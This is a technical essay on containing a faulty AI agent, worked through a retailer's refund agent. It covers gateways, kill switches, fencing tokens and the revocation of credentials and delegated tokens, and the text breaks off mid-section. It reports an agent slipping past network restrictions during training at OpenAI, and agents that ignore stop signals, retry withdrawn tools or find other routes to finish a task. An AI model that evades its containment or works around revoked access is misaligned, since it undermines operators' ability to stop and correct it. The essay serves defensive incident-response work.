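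A "yes" to one of these questions should raise the estimate of how many agents have the fault, but it does not prove that the others have it. If all 200 of the retailer's agents run the same model, a rule to stop every agent that shares a model with a faulty one would halt the platform at each incident. Other evidence should also move the estimate up or down. For example, if 150 agents have run the new version for a week without trouble, the version is a less likely cause.

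A fault in a shared model is the hardest case because stopping the refund agent leaves the other 199 agents just as likely to go wrong. Any neighbouring agent that took over the refund agent's work would have the same fault and might show it through different tools, so staff are a safer fallback.

### OpenAI's incident of 20 September 2026

The September incident at OpenAI shows how much time a response can lose after a monitor has done its job. During training, an agent had the task of identifying a person from biographical clues. It was not supposed to have internet access, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS* gives the times from OpenAI's report:

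| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:50:23 | The agent receives its first reply from outside |
| 10:02:11 | The monitoring system raises a top-priority alert |
| Before 10:05:11 | A human reviewer acknowledges the alert |
| 12:34:30 | The run stops |

The monitor took 12 minutes to raise the alert, and the run continued for another two hours and 32 minutes. OpenAI had expected the run to shut down automatically, but it did not. The company said confusion over whether to end the run added to the delay. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that someone stopped the run manually.

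The agent did little damage in that time. After a test question, it sent the chatbot 18 more, most of them containing clues from its task, and it never identified the person. With the same delays, the refund agent would have cost the retailer about $9,400 before the alert and almost $122,000 after it. A faster detector could have saved at most the $9,400.

In August, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* had already listed centralising and strengthening the company's response process among its improvements after the July attack. The confusion in September suggests that this change had not yet given reviewers a clear rule for ending a run, or that they did not know the rule.

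After stopping the one run, OpenAI paused much more of its work. On 25 September it disclosed the incident and said it had suspended training, evaluation and tool-using work with its most capable models. The exact scope is unclear, because *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who wrote that "all inference" for those models had stopped, which would include answering questions without tools. According to *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026), OpenAI considered the incident less serious than its earlier ones.

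The questions about scope support a wide pause, even though it may look out of proportion to a minor incident. The gap was in restrictions that other runs could depend on, so stopping a single agent would not have closed it. OpenAI's review also found other cases of external access that had not received the expected level of alert. The company could not be sure it had seen every case, and the agents involved were among its most capable.

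The pause was expensive for OpenAI, whose business depends on new models. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops. OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. It did not resume training the model involved in the incident and planned a fresh run instead.

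### Automatic and human authority

Software can act before a person has read the alert, but a person may have information that the software lacks, such as that the retailer announced a recall this morning. In OpenAI's case, the automatic shutdown did not work, and the people who could have acted in its place were unsure what to do. The retailer needs to set out what the software may do alone, what a person must decide, and what happens if neither acts.

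Human approval can be quick. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a prototype that investigates suspicious logins and recommends which computers to isolate. It changes nothing until a person clicks to approve. The median time from detection to approval was 6.3 seconds, long enough for the refund agent to pay two refunds. The prototype deals with computers rather than agents, and a real analyst may be away from the screen at night. Approval within a few seconds also leaves little time to question the recommendation. Still, the result suggests that OpenAI's long delay came more from unclear authority than from having a person involved.

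A sensible division of the work lets software take only steps that staff can reverse. The software may slow or pause the refund agent, block its payments at the gateway or hold its queued refunds. Only a person may delete the queue, erase the agent's memory or terminate a process whose state has not been saved, because a mistake there would destroy work or evidence. Under this rule the retailer can set its alarms to go off early, since a false alarm interrupts service for some minutes and does little other harm.

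Whether a stop can be undone depends on how the software carries it out. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that reviews what developers' agents are doing when they run on its models, and can automatically stop a conversation that looks dangerous. OpenAI warns that a flag does not prove the agent acted against its instructions, and that there is no general way to resume a stopped conversation. A false alarm therefore destroys work if the developer has not saved the agent's progress elsewhere. Developers also have to provide their own safeguards for some kinds of request, because some produce alerts but no automatic stop, and others get no monitoring of this kind.

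Reversible steps can still have permanent effects. The retailer can unblock the refund agent in a second, but it may not win back a customer who gave up waiting. An outsider who learns what triggers the alarm could also set it off to shut down refunds on the busiest day of the year. So there should also be a limit on how many agents the software can stop on its own. The retailer might let it stop up to ten agents, the number in one cell, and require a person for anything wider. Gruetzemacher likewise considers automatic breakers generally unsuitable for the most drastic shutdowns, because a false alarm would do too much harm.

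People need equally definite rules. Anyone on duty should be able to stop an agent without asking permission, but only the people named in its registry entry may restart it. If the staff cannot agree within five minutes whether an alarm is real, the agent should stop until they do. A rule like this would have settled the question at OpenAI by about 10:10. But an agent that stops at midnight and waits eight hours for its owner costs the retailer $72,000. The retailer can avoid most of that by paying someone with authority to be on call.

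### The case against relying on kill switches

A kill switch is a control that ends an agent's activity at once. Some security writers no longer trust kill switches but still consider containment viable, a position Smith (2026) summarizes in *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*.

A stop switch may not work when someone needs it, as OpenAI found in September. It may also appear to work when it has not. An alert in OpenAI's developer service can record that the system registered a block, but the company warns that this does not confirm that execution stopped. Stopping an agent does not undo actions it has already taken. If many agents are working together, as in the attack on Hugging Face, stopping one leaves the rest active.

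Another objection is that managers who see a kill switch work may consider the incident over and put too little effort into finding the cause. Gruetzemacher argues that lifting containment without removing the threat restores the original situation. If a false entry in the customer notes caused the refunds, the agent will resume issuing them as soon as someone restarts it.

These are strong reasons not to depend on a kill switch alone, but one is still useful. A switch that ends the refund agent's payments saves $800 a minute, even if the customer notes stay wrong for a week. It also gives investigators time to work without losses mounting. Wang and colleagues warn against abrupt termination but still keep it for critical cases where milder measures have failed.

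A block at the gateway is more dependable than a request to the agent's own process, which may not respond. The retailer should have both and test them separately. If each failed one time in five, and the failures were independent, both would fail one time in 25. The failures would not be independent if one control panel operated both, because a single fault in the panel could disable both.

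## Isolating an agent or a tool

A responder can try to quarantine the refund agent by telling it to stop, but the agent may not obey. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tested how well five agents from three vendors obey such signals from the systems they use, and found that compliance depended strongly on the model. The paper treats the signals as a request for cooperation and says that stopping a running agent takes enforcement, such as killing its process.

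In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) go further and have the agent repair the harm it causes. After a step, the agent checks a rule written in plain language, such as whether it has just copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If it has, it deletes the copy with its own tools and ends the task. In tests on three kinds of agent, this method detected more than 90 per cent of incidents and repaired more than 95 per cent. It may work well for errors that an agent can recognise, but a refund agent that mistakes settled requests for open ones may do so again when it checks its own work. The agent also needs working tools to make repairs, and quarantine removes them. The responder therefore has to isolate the refund agent from outside.

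### The order of steps for an agent

1. Refuse the agent's calls at the tool gateway.
2. Stop the scheduler, the program that starts agents, from restarting it.
3. Hold its queued work.
4. Cut its network connections, except the route for evidence.
5. Suspend its processes and save its context, memory and disk.
6. Find and hold its sub-agents and scheduled jobs.

The gateway is the first place to act because one rule there stops most of the loss and leaves the agent's state intact. The agent's own framework is a poor place for the rule because, in all six frameworks Khan tested, a tool call could take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Pausing was also unreliable. In 1,200 runs on tasks chosen to provoke the problem, 215 carried out an action while the framework was supposed to be waiting for a person's approval. None did so when every action had to pass through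 a separate gate that Khan built. The gate keeps a list of cancelled runs and refuses their actions however late they arrive. But cancelling a run also makes the gate discard any actions it was holding for approval. The retailer would want to copy those first, since some may be refunds it owes.

The next step is to keep the scheduler from restarting the agent. The later steps make the agent look dead, and many schedulers replace a dead process with a new one, perhaps on another machine where the network cut doesn't apply.

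The retailer also needs to deal with queued work quickly, because other workers can pay the queued refunds without the agent. It should hold the messages so that workers cannot pick them up but staff can still read them. If several agents share the queue, the harness must already have labelled each message with the agent that sent it.

The network cut closes routes that avoid the gateway. Khan also ran tools in a closed network where they could reach only the gate, so a tool that a developer had forgotten to connect to the gate failed with an error instead of acting unnoticed. A network cut does not block effects that need no network, such as those passed through a file that another program reads, a message between programs on the same machine, or shared memory. For example, the refund agent might add lines to a file from which a nightly job makes payments. Khan found that a strict operating-system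 filter blocked all three routes, which were open without it. For the evidence route, it is safer for an outside collector to fetch the data than for the agent to send it, because an agent that can send evidence can send other things.

Suspending a process stops it without erasing its memory. The responder can then save the disk, the context (the text that the harness would send to the model next), and the rest of the harness's memory, including half-finished calls. The model doesn't change between calls, so the responder only needs to record its version.

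The responder searches for sub-agents last because that search takes longest. This order is safe only if the gateway checks the whole delegation chain. Otherwise, the responder should block the three sub-agents immediately after the refund agent. Wang and colleagues suggest that restrictions on an agent may need to extend to its sub-agents.

NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to map and restrict the ways an agent could persist. A map made before an incident shortens the search for leftover jobs. The retailer's map might list timers, retries, subscriptions that start a program when an event occurs, and standing requests to other agents. The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible. If the retailer discards each machine after one task, leftover jobs have few places to keep running. During an incident, it must stop discarding machines to preserve the evidence on them.

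### Saving state first or cutting access first

Experts disagree about whether to save the agent's state before or after cutting its access. AWS's automated sequence saves the state first. Dehghantanha recommends isolating the agent, blocking its outgoing traffic and revoking its credentials before taking a snapshot.

The case for saving first is that cutting access can destroy evidence that investigators need. A harness may respond to refused calls by closing the session and deleting its temporary files. Refused calls also fill the context. If the refund agent keeps attempting 20 refunds a minute, and each attempt and refusal adds 500 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), the context grows by 10,000 tokens a minute. If it has room for 100,000 more tokens, it fills in ten minutes. The harness may then replace the older text with a summary, which could lose the message that set off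 the refunds.

The argument for cutting off the agent before saving evidence is that the harm continues while the evidence is being saved, and an agent that can delete files may delete some of it in that time.

A rough estimate can show whether to save evidence or cut an agent's access first. Suppose cutting the refund agent's access first has a 10 per cent chance of destroying evidence, and losing the evidence would add $4,000 to the cost of the investigation. Saving the evidence first is then worth $400 on average, which the agent pays out in 30 seconds. If the save takes longer than that, the retailer should cut access first. For an agent that writes slightly inaccurate product descriptions, a few more minutes of access cost almost nothing, so saving the evidence first is usually better.

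Most of the disagreement disappears if the operator can block the agent at a gateway and suspend it right afterwards, before its context fills. The operator has to choose only if cutting off the agent requires destroying its process or machine.

Dehghantanha also mentions pausing an agent's actions, or switching it to a dry run, while keeping its session. In a dry run, tools report what they would have done without doing it. This lets staff watch a faulty agent safely, but the agent may believe the reported actions really happened. The refund agent might write in customers' notes that the shop had paid them, so during a dry run it should write to a separate copy of the notes.

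### Leases and fencing tokens

If a responder suspends the refund agent and later resumes it, the process continues from the same instruction, even if it was about to pay a refund. This is a known problem in distributed systems, where processes also pause by accident. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, lists several causes, including garbage collection that occasionally takes minutes and a stop signal sent by mistake.

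Many systems use a lease to ensure that only one worker does a job at a time. A lease is a lock that expires after a set time, so a worker that crashes cannot hold it forever. But a paused worker may resume after its lease has expired and finish a write it had already begun. Checking the lease just before writing doesn't solve this, because the worker may pause between the check and the write.

Kleppmann's solution is a fencing token, a number that increases each time a worker acquires the lease. The worker sends its number with every write, and the store refuses any number lower than the highest it has already processed. Suppose the refund agent holds the lease on the retailer's refund records:

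| Event | Highest number in the store | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The refund agent writes with number 33 | 33 | Accepted |
| The responder suspends it just before another write, and its lease expires | 33 | No write arrives |
| A replacement acquires the lease and writes with number 34 | 34 | Accepted |
| Someone resumes the refund agent, which sends its write with number 33 | 34 | Refused |

The store has to block outdated writes, because the service that grants leases cannot stop a write. A demonstration included with etcd, a program that other software uses for coordination, shows how this works. The operator revokes the first client's lease by hand, and a second client takes over and writes. When the first client resumes, it still tries to write, and the store rejects the write because the client's version number is out of date. Hazelcast, which sells a similar product, also relies on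 the outside service to reject the old number.

Fencing leaves a gap when used for quarantine, because the store starts refusing number 33 only after it has processed a write with number 34. If the replacement takes ten minutes to start, or clerks take over and never acquire the lease, a late write from the refund agent still succeeds. The responder should raise the store's minimum to 34 when blocking the agent at the gateway. Khan's gate doesn't have this gap, because it refuses a cancelled run by name whether or not anything has replaced it.

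The method also assumes that the newest holder of the lease is the right one. This is reasonable when the old worker was merely slow, but it can be wrong when the old worker is a faulty agent. If the scheduler restarts the faulty refund agent after a healthy replacement has acquired number 34, the restarted agent may acquire number 35, and the store would then accept its writes and refuse the replacement's. This is another reason to deal with the scheduler early. The harness or gateway should attach the number, because a model that wrote its own could copy a newer one from a log.

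Databases and file stores can often enforce fencing through conditional writes, which succeed only if a record still has the expected version. Email servers, text-message services and most payment providers cannot enforce it, because they have no field for the fencing number and keep no record of the highest one received. Many payment providers do accept an idempotency key, a unique label used to recognise and ignore repeated requests, but the key does not stop a late refund request that the provider has not received before.

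For these services, the retailer's gateway has to check the number before passing a request on, and it can't recall requests it has already sent. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds. With that delay, 30 false refunds worth $1,200 could already be on their way when the gateway starts refusing the agent's requests. The retailer could ask the provider to hold them, if the provider offers that.

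### Withdrawing a tool that many agents use

Suppose instead that the fault is in the payment tool. A new version reports some successful refunds as failed, so agents issue them again. The retailer should withdraw the tool from all 12 agents that use it and let them keep using their other tools.

The gateway can refuse calls to the new version, and the registry can stop offering it to agents that start later. Both should identify the exact version, because a label such as "latest" could bring it back at the next restart. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to disable a suspicious tool immediately, replace any keys it could have accessed and monitor them for misuse. The gateway can send calls to the previous version of the payment tool if that version still works and can read the records the new version wrote.

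Next, the retailer needs a list of the agents that called the faulty version. The Isle of Man centre recommends logging every tool call with the tool's name, the parameters and the target system. To identify these agents, the log should also include the tool's version. If the new version ran for eight hours while the refund agent worked at its normal rate, staff have 960 of that agent's refunds to check, and then those of the other 11 agents. Some agents, such as one that reads refund totals to write a sales report, may also have used the tool's results without calling it.

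If no earlier version is safe, the retailer can offer a reduced service in which agents look up past refunds and accept new requests for later payment. Before doing so, it should check whether any monitoring agent relies on the tool. Wang and colleagues warn that blocking an agent that oversees risk could disrupt supervision across a trading desk. Similarly, an agent that checks the retailer's payments for fraud may need to keep read-only access.

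An agent may keep retrying a withdrawn tool. An ordinary program follows a fixed rule when a call fails, but an agent's harness may retry automatically and the model may then decide to try again. If the model asks five times and the harness makes three attempts each time, one refund produces 15 calls. Wang and colleagues recommend giving contained agents feedback they can interpret, so they don't get stuck in loops. An error such as "service unavailable" encourages the agent to try again. A more useful reply would say that staff have withdrawn the tool and that retrying will not work, and tell the agent to mark the request as held and move on. Since the model may ignore this, the gateway should also limit how many refused calls an agent can make.

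An agent may also look for another way to finish its task. If it cannot pay a refund, it might issue store credit or ask another agent to pay. But the faulty tool's output may show that a customer is still owed money she has already received, in which case store credit would pay her twice. The retailer can prevent this by restricting the effect as well as the tool. Until staff have corrected the records, the gateway would hold any call that gives a customer money or credit, whichever tool the agent uses. This will delay credit that some customers are owed, so staff should lift the rule as soon as they can.

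### Keeping refunds going

While the refund agent is in quarantine, genuine requests still arrive at about two a minute. If a clerk needs three minutes for each, six clerks can just keep up. A standby agent costs less but may have the same fault. It should start without the old agent's memory, and with a model version and instructions that nobody suspects of causing the fault.

If the refund agent stopped after making a payment but before recording it, whoever takes over may pay the customer again. Khan found that LangGraph, an agent framework, can also repeat an action when a run resumes after an approval pause, because both its Python and JavaScript versions restart the interrupted step from the beginning.

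The retailer can reduce this risk by building each idempotency key from the order number, so that a second refund for the same order carries the same key whoever sends it. A new key for every attempt would not protect against duplicates. Khan's gate detects repeats only within a single run, so it would treat the replacement's payment as new, and the payment provider would have to catch the repeat. The provider would also ignore a legitimate second refund on the same order, so a clerk would have to handle it.

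The held work may include the request that caused the failure. If a standby agent picks it up, that agent may fail in the same way, and so may the next one. Distributed systems use a dead-letter queue for such cases. After a message fails a set number of times, the system moves it to this separate queue for a person to examine and continues processing the others.

That method assumes that a bad message produces errors. A request with planted instructions may instead cause 20 successful payments a minute and no errors. The responder therefore has to select requests on suspicion, starting with the one that the refund agent was handling when the false refunds began. The ten minutes before that add about 20 more, few enough for clerks to process by hand. If the cause was an older customer note, it will not be among them, so the standby agent should start with a low refund limit while someone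 watches it. If staff find a malicious message or document, the Isle of Man centre advises blocking it so that the system cannot retrieve it again.

### Checking that isolation holds

To test the isolation, staff can send each tool a harmless request under the refund agent's identity and confirm that the gateway refuses it. They should also send the same request as a healthy agent and confirm that it succeeds; otherwise, a tool that was down could make the isolation look successful. Khan took a similar precaution when testing file restrictions. The test first confirmed that the system blocked a forbidden write, so a system that enforced nothing could not pass.

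Staff should also check the payment provider's records, which include payments made by routes that nobody thought to block. A short check can miss infrequent payments. If an overlooked sub-agent makes one false refund every ten minutes on average, at random times, there is a 37 per cent chance of seeing none in ten minutes and a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in half an hour. Even a half-hour check would miss a payment scheduled for the next day, so staff have to search the scheduler for such jobs and keep watching until the longest timer in use has run out.

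One common failure is a restart under the same identity. An engineer on the next shift, unaware of the quarantine, may see that the refund agent is down and start it again, or an unrelated update may restart every registered agent. To prevent this, the retailer can record the quarantine in its registry and make every method of starting an agent check the registry first. The gateway rule should name the agent's registered identity, because its process number and machine may change when it restarts.

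A forgotten scheduled job is harder to catch because it may run under the scheduler's identity instead of the agent's. Suppose 300 of the false refunds failed at first, and the harness scheduled them to be retried the following night. The gateway blocks calls from the refund agent, but the retries come from the scheduler, so the retailer pays out $12,000 while the agent is still suspended. To prevent this, the harness has to label each job with the agent that created it, and the gateway has to check that label as well as the caller.

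## Revoking the agent's credentials

Quarantine stops the refund agent but leaves its credentials valid, and there may be copies the responder hasn't found. A forgotten sub-agent could have one, or an outsider the agent sent it to. If the payment tool accepts a copy from a request that bypasses the gateway, the false refunds can continue. Revoking the credentials makes them stop working for anyone who has a copy.

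### What an agent may hold

Many of an agent's credentials come from OAuth, a set of internet standards that lets a program act for a person or company without learning their password. An authorization server gives the program an access token to present to tools. It may also issue a refresh token, which the program exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. An agent can also hold several other kinds of credential, and each kind is revoked differently.

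| Credential | How to withdraw it | What may keep working |
|---|---|---|
| API key, a fixed string that identifies the caller | Deactivate or delete it at the service that issued it | The key, until the change reaches every server |
| OAuth refresh token | Send a revocation request to the authorization server | Access tokens already obtained with it |
| OAuth access token that tools look up at the server | Revoke it at the server | Earlier answers that a tool has stored |
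| Self-contained signed token, which carries its own permissions and expiry time | Wait for it to expire, or block it at every tool | The token, at any tool without the block |
| Workload certificate, which proves a program's identity | Stop renewing it and add it to a revocation list | The certificate, at servers with an old list |
| Cloud role session, a temporary login with a role's permissions | Attach a policy to the role that denies everything | Jobs the session has already started |
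| A user's grant, such as permission to read her mailbox | Withdraw it at the service where she gave it | Tokens issued under the grant |
| Secrets the agent has read | Replace each one at its source | Any copy, until staff replace the secret |

API keys and most access tokens are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who has a copy. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design proposal, would keep an agent's keys in hardware that prevents copying, so a stolen credential would be useless on another machine. The faulty agent could still use its key from its own machine, so it would also need to be quarantined.

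The secrets an agent has read are the hardest to list, because nobody issued them to it. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes tests with decoy credentials, which have no legitimate use and trigger revocation when used. One legitimate agent had the correct key in its prompt but fetched a debugging page, used the decoy key it found there instead, and lost its access. A single case doesn't show how often agents do this, but it is a reason not to rely on the list of credentials issued to the agent.

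*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft of best practices for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), would forbid giving the model access to any credentials. The harness or gateway would attach them to each call instead. This would keep the payment key out of the refund agent's context, but the agent could still read a password that an employee had pasted into a customer's notes. According to the draft's record, an IETF working group had adopted it by September 2026 and replaced it with its own version, so the details may change.

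### The order of withdrawal

1. Stop the issue of new credentials to the agent and its sub-agents.
2. Withdraw the agent's grant and refresh token.
3. End its live sessions.
4. Withdraw any tokens it passed on.
5. Replace the secrets it could have read.

If the responder starts by revoking an access token, the harness may request another, as it does whenever one expires. The responder therefore has to stop new tokens from being issued before revoking existing ones. This block should also cover any copy of the refund agent that the scheduler might start.

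The refresh token comes next because the agent can use it to get more access tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard request for revoking either kind of token. A server that revokes a refresh token should also revoke the access tokens from the same grant, if it supports revoking them. The standard doesn't require a server that revokes an access token to revoke the refresh token too, and if the refresh token stays valid, the agent can get a new access token within seconds.

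The server accepts a revocation request only from the program that received the token, and it checks that program's login if it has one. If the responder has already deleted the refund agent's login, the server may refuse the request, and the responder will need to use an administrator's control instead. The server also returns the same success code for invalid tokens as for real ones, so the revocation will appear to succeed even if the responder mistypes the token.

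Revoking a token may not end live sessions, because some tools check the token only when a connection opens. For a cloud role, the deny policy that AWS recommends also blocks sessions that are already open, because AWS checks the role's policies at each request. If other agents use the same role, the policy blocks them too.

Replacing the secrets the agent has read usually takes longest and can interrupt other programs, so it comes last. But staff should replace an especially dangerous secret sooner. If the refund agent has read the retailer's master key to its payment provider, for example, they should replace that key at once.

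### Why a signed token outlives its revocation

Suppose the authorization server issues the refund agent a self-contained token at 10:04. The token contains the agent's name, permission to pay refunds and an expiry time of 11:04, and the server signs it. When the agent presents the token, the payment tool verifies the signature with a public key it has already stored, checks the permission and expiry time, and pays the refund. The tool never contacts the server, so the check is fast and works even when the server is down.

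At 10:05 the responder revokes the token, and the server records this in its own database. At 10:06 somebody presents a copy of the token to the tool. The tool makes the payment because revocation didn't change the token, which still has a correct signature and 58 minutes left before it expires.

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares revoking credentials to cache coherence in computer hardware. Each processor keeps its own cached copies of data in shared memory. When one processor changes the data, the other copies are out of date, and the hardware updates or discards them. A token is likewise a cached copy of a permission, and revocation changes the original.

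The hardware method assumes that a message about the change can reach every cache, which is true of processors because they are physically wired together. The retailer, however, may not know every tool that accepts its tokens, and a tool may be offline when the message goes out. Parakhin accepts that the two problems are alike only in how they operate, and that software has to supply the guarantees that hardware gets from its wiring.

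### The exposure window in four parts

For a credential, the exposure window has four parts:

exposure window = detection + decision + propagation + remaining token life

Detection ends when the alarm is raised, and decision ends when the order to revoke is given. Propagation is the time the order takes to reach the servers that issue or check credentials. Remaining token life is how long a token keeps working after that at tools that don't check whether it has been revoked.

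Suppose detection takes two minutes and the decision three, so the retailer has lost $4,000 by the time it decides. The server then stops issuing tokens. If it had issued a 60-minute token just before the decision, somebody with a usable copy could pay out 1,200 more refunds, worth $48,000. With a five-minute token, the limit is 100 refunds, or $4,000. On average, a token is halfway through its life at the time of the decision, which halves both figures. Cutting detection from two minutes to one would save $800, while switching to five-minute tokens could save up to $44,000.

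These limits hold only if the copy is used to issue refunds no faster than the agent's rate of 20 a minute, and an outsider's program might work much faster. Slow propagation also raises the limits. If the server takes a minute to stop, it may issue a fresh 60-minute token at the end of that minute, which raises the possible loss after the decision to $48,800.

Propagation can take much longer than a minute. Aikido, a security company, deleted Google API keys and kept sending requests with them. Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes* reports that the keys kept working for a median of about 16 minutes over ten trials. If the retailer's payment key behaved the same way, the median delay would cost $12,800 and the longest, 23 minutes, would cost $18,400. Staff would get no warning, because Google's console immediately shows a key as deleted, according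 to Hackread's *Deleted Google API Keys Remain Active up to 23 Minutes, Study Finds*.

Aikido found that other Google credentials stopped working sooner, after about one minute for a newer kind of key for Gemini models and about five seconds for service account keys. Google's size therefore doesn't make the long delay unavoidable. Google first closed Aikido's report as "won't fix". Enterprise DNA reports that by 22 May 2026 Google had reopened it with its highest priority, but had given no date for a fix.

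### Ways to shorten the window, and their costs

The table compares the main remedies, again at 20 refunds a minute and with a server that records the revocation at once.

| Remedy | Greatest loss after the decision | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None: 60-minute token that tools never check | $48,000 | None |
| Five-minute token | $4,000 | 12 times as many renewals |
| Check with the server on every call | Close to zero | A network trip for each call |
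| Check, but reuse each answer for 30 seconds | $400 | Fewer trips, but a stored answer may be out of date |
| Event pushed to tools within 30 seconds | $400, or $48,000 if it never arrives | Every tool has to receive events and act on them |
| Token that works for ten refunds | $400 | Tools have to share one count |

Kasselman and colleagues favour short token lifetimes and describe them as an alternative to explicit revocation. Short lifetimes require nothing new from the tools, which already read the expiry time, but they make agents depend more on the authorization server. Suppose 200 agents renew their tokens only at expiry, and the server is down for ten minutes. All 200 stop if tokens last five minutes, compared with about 33 if tokens last 60 minutes and their expiry times are evenly spread.

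A tool can check every call by sending the token to the authorization server to confirm that it is still active. RFC 7662, the OAuth standard for this check, calls it introspection. It gives the tightest control but generates much more traffic than short-lived tokens. If each of the 200 agents makes ten tool calls a minute, the server must handle 120,000 checks an hour, compared with 2,400 renewals an hour for five-minute tokens. The retailer could reserve the check for tools that move money and use short-lived tokens elsewhere. A tool that cannot reach the server should refuse payments, for the same reason that the gateway should.

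Tools can avoid constantly checking whether credentials are still valid if the server notifies them of revocations. The OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines messages for this, such as one for the end of a session. A companion standard, the Shared Signals Framework (SSF), delivers them within and between companies. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved both as final in September 2025. The first interoperability tests of the final versions followed in October, according to the Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025).

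Adoption is harder to judge. *Why CAEP matters now* (Tulshibagwale, 2025) lists Google, Apple, IBM and Okta among the companies adopting these standards. Tulshibagwale is chief technology officer at SGNL, which is also on the list, and a list of suppliers doesn't show how many of their customers could cut off an agent this way. A profile for making different companies' CAEP products work together is still unfinished. In September 2026 the working group decided to revise it and restart the reviews (OpenID Foundation, *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification*, 2026).

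A pushed event can also fail after its sender has a receipt for it, so a receipt is poor evidence of revocation. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, built a system with eight tool gateways and two receivers, each of which passed revocations on to four of the gateways. They blocked the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored each revocation, but its gateways never got it. In every round, 112 of 225 calls that should have failed went through. Those were the calls handled by the cut-off gateways, so the proportion follows from the design and doesn't show how often such faults occur in practice.

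Liu and colleagues repeated the test with a working agent on ten tasks. When the revocation reached the gateways, they refused all 31 of the agent's further calls. When it did not, the agent made 344 further calls, which produced 145 changes to files and databases. The retailer should therefore combine pushed revocation events with short credential lifetimes, so that a lost message costs it at most $4,000.

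A credential can also limit the loss by expiring after a fixed number of uses. Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, simulated an agent that performs 100 operations per unit of time. After revocation, it carried out 6,000 unauthorised operations with a time-limited credential, 2,400 with a delayed check on use, 500 with pushed revocation, and 50 with a credential good for 50 uses. These results mostly follow from the settings, since 6,000 is 100 operations per unit of time multiplied by a credential lifetime of 60 units. The first three figures grow with the agent's speed, while the use limit keeps the fourth from rising above 50.

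Limiting a token by number of refunds suits the refund agent, which works ten times faster when it is faulty. At its normal rate of two refunds a minute, a token good for ten refunds lasts five minutes, so it needs renewal as often as a five-minute token. When a faulty agent pays 20 refunds a minute, the token runs out after 30 seconds. The loss is at most $400, compared with $4,000 for a five-minute token.

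However, a self-contained token doesn't record how many times it has been used. If two gateways keep separate counts, anyone holding a copy of the token can pay ten refunds through each. The limit also applies to each credential separately, as Parakhin notes for agents that delegate work. If the refund agent and its three sub-agents each hold a ten-use token, together they can pay 40 refunds, worth $1,600.

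### Tokens passed on to sub-agents

A sub-agent may have used the refund agent's token to obtain its own. In token exchange, a program sends the authorization server one token and receives another, often with narrower permissions. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines this as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the two tokens. It says that passing on revocations may be desirable but leaves this to each implementation. The server may also issue a refresh token if the program needs access after the original credential has stopped working. A sub-agent with a refresh token could keep renewing its access long after the responder revoked the refund agent's token.

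The retailer can reduce this risk by setting its server to refuse refresh tokens in exchanges and to make each new token expire no later than the one it came from. It should also ask for tokens that name both the sub-agent and the agent it acts for. The standard has a field that can record the whole chain of delegation. The gateway needs that chain to refuse everything that descends from the refund agent. The alternative, impersonation, gives the sub-agent a token that makes it look exactly like the refund agent. One rule then blocks both, but investigators cannot tell from the tool's log which of them paid a refund.

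Some tokens let their holder make a narrower version without contacting the server. This saves time, but the new token is harder to trace because the server has no record of it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), an OpenID Foundation paper, calls revocation in such systems "largely unsolved" and recommends shared signals and limits on use.

In several proposed designs, revoking a parent token also revokes its children. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes tokens that each refer to their parent. A tool follows these references back to the first token and refuses the call if any token in the chain is invalid. This lets the responder cut off a whole branch by revoking one token, but each further level of delegation requires another check, which adds delay. If a check takes five milliseconds, a call from the fourth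 level waits 20 milliseconds, which is little compared with a model call that lasts seconds.

Another design cuts off sub-agents without having to find them first. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes earlier work on heartbeat-bound credentials, where a sub-agent's credentials lapse if its parent stops regularly proving that it is still live. If a proof is due every 30 seconds, a sub-agent could keep paying refunds for about 30 seconds after the proofs stop, at a cost of $400.

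This is a version of the lease, and it works well when a parent crashes. But a faulty agent may keep running and sending proofs while it pays false refunds. The responder has to either suspend the agent or have the authorization server reject its proofs. For the same reason, the software that sends the proofs should not restart automatically after a quarantine.

Cancelling every descendant can revoke permissions that are still valid. Suppose one of the three sub-agents also writes messages for the retailer's delivery agent. It then has permissions from two parents, only one of which is faulty. *VERA* (2026) proposes a way to revoke a single link in such a network of permissions, with signed records that other organisations can check without consulting a central registry at the time of the call. The sub-agent would lose the permissions granted by the refund agent but keep those granted by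 the delivery agent.

The responder must then stop the sub-agent from finishing the refund agent's work with the permission it still has. Zhu and Wang would let a shared worker continue only after the system explicitly moves it to an authority that doesn't depend on the revoked one. Their method also accounts separately for jobs the worker had already started. To do this, the retailer needs a record of who gave permission to whom, such as the delegation graph in Wang and colleagues' framework, which tracks the permissions that sub-agents inherit.

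### Replacing a key that 12 agents share

Revocation is simplest when each agent has its own identity. In one test in *Optional Traps*, three agents used decoy credentials and lost access at the first use. The gateway refused their next 58 requests, and the other agents in the group kept working. If the refund agent shares an API key with 11 others, the retailer cannot do this and has to replace the key:

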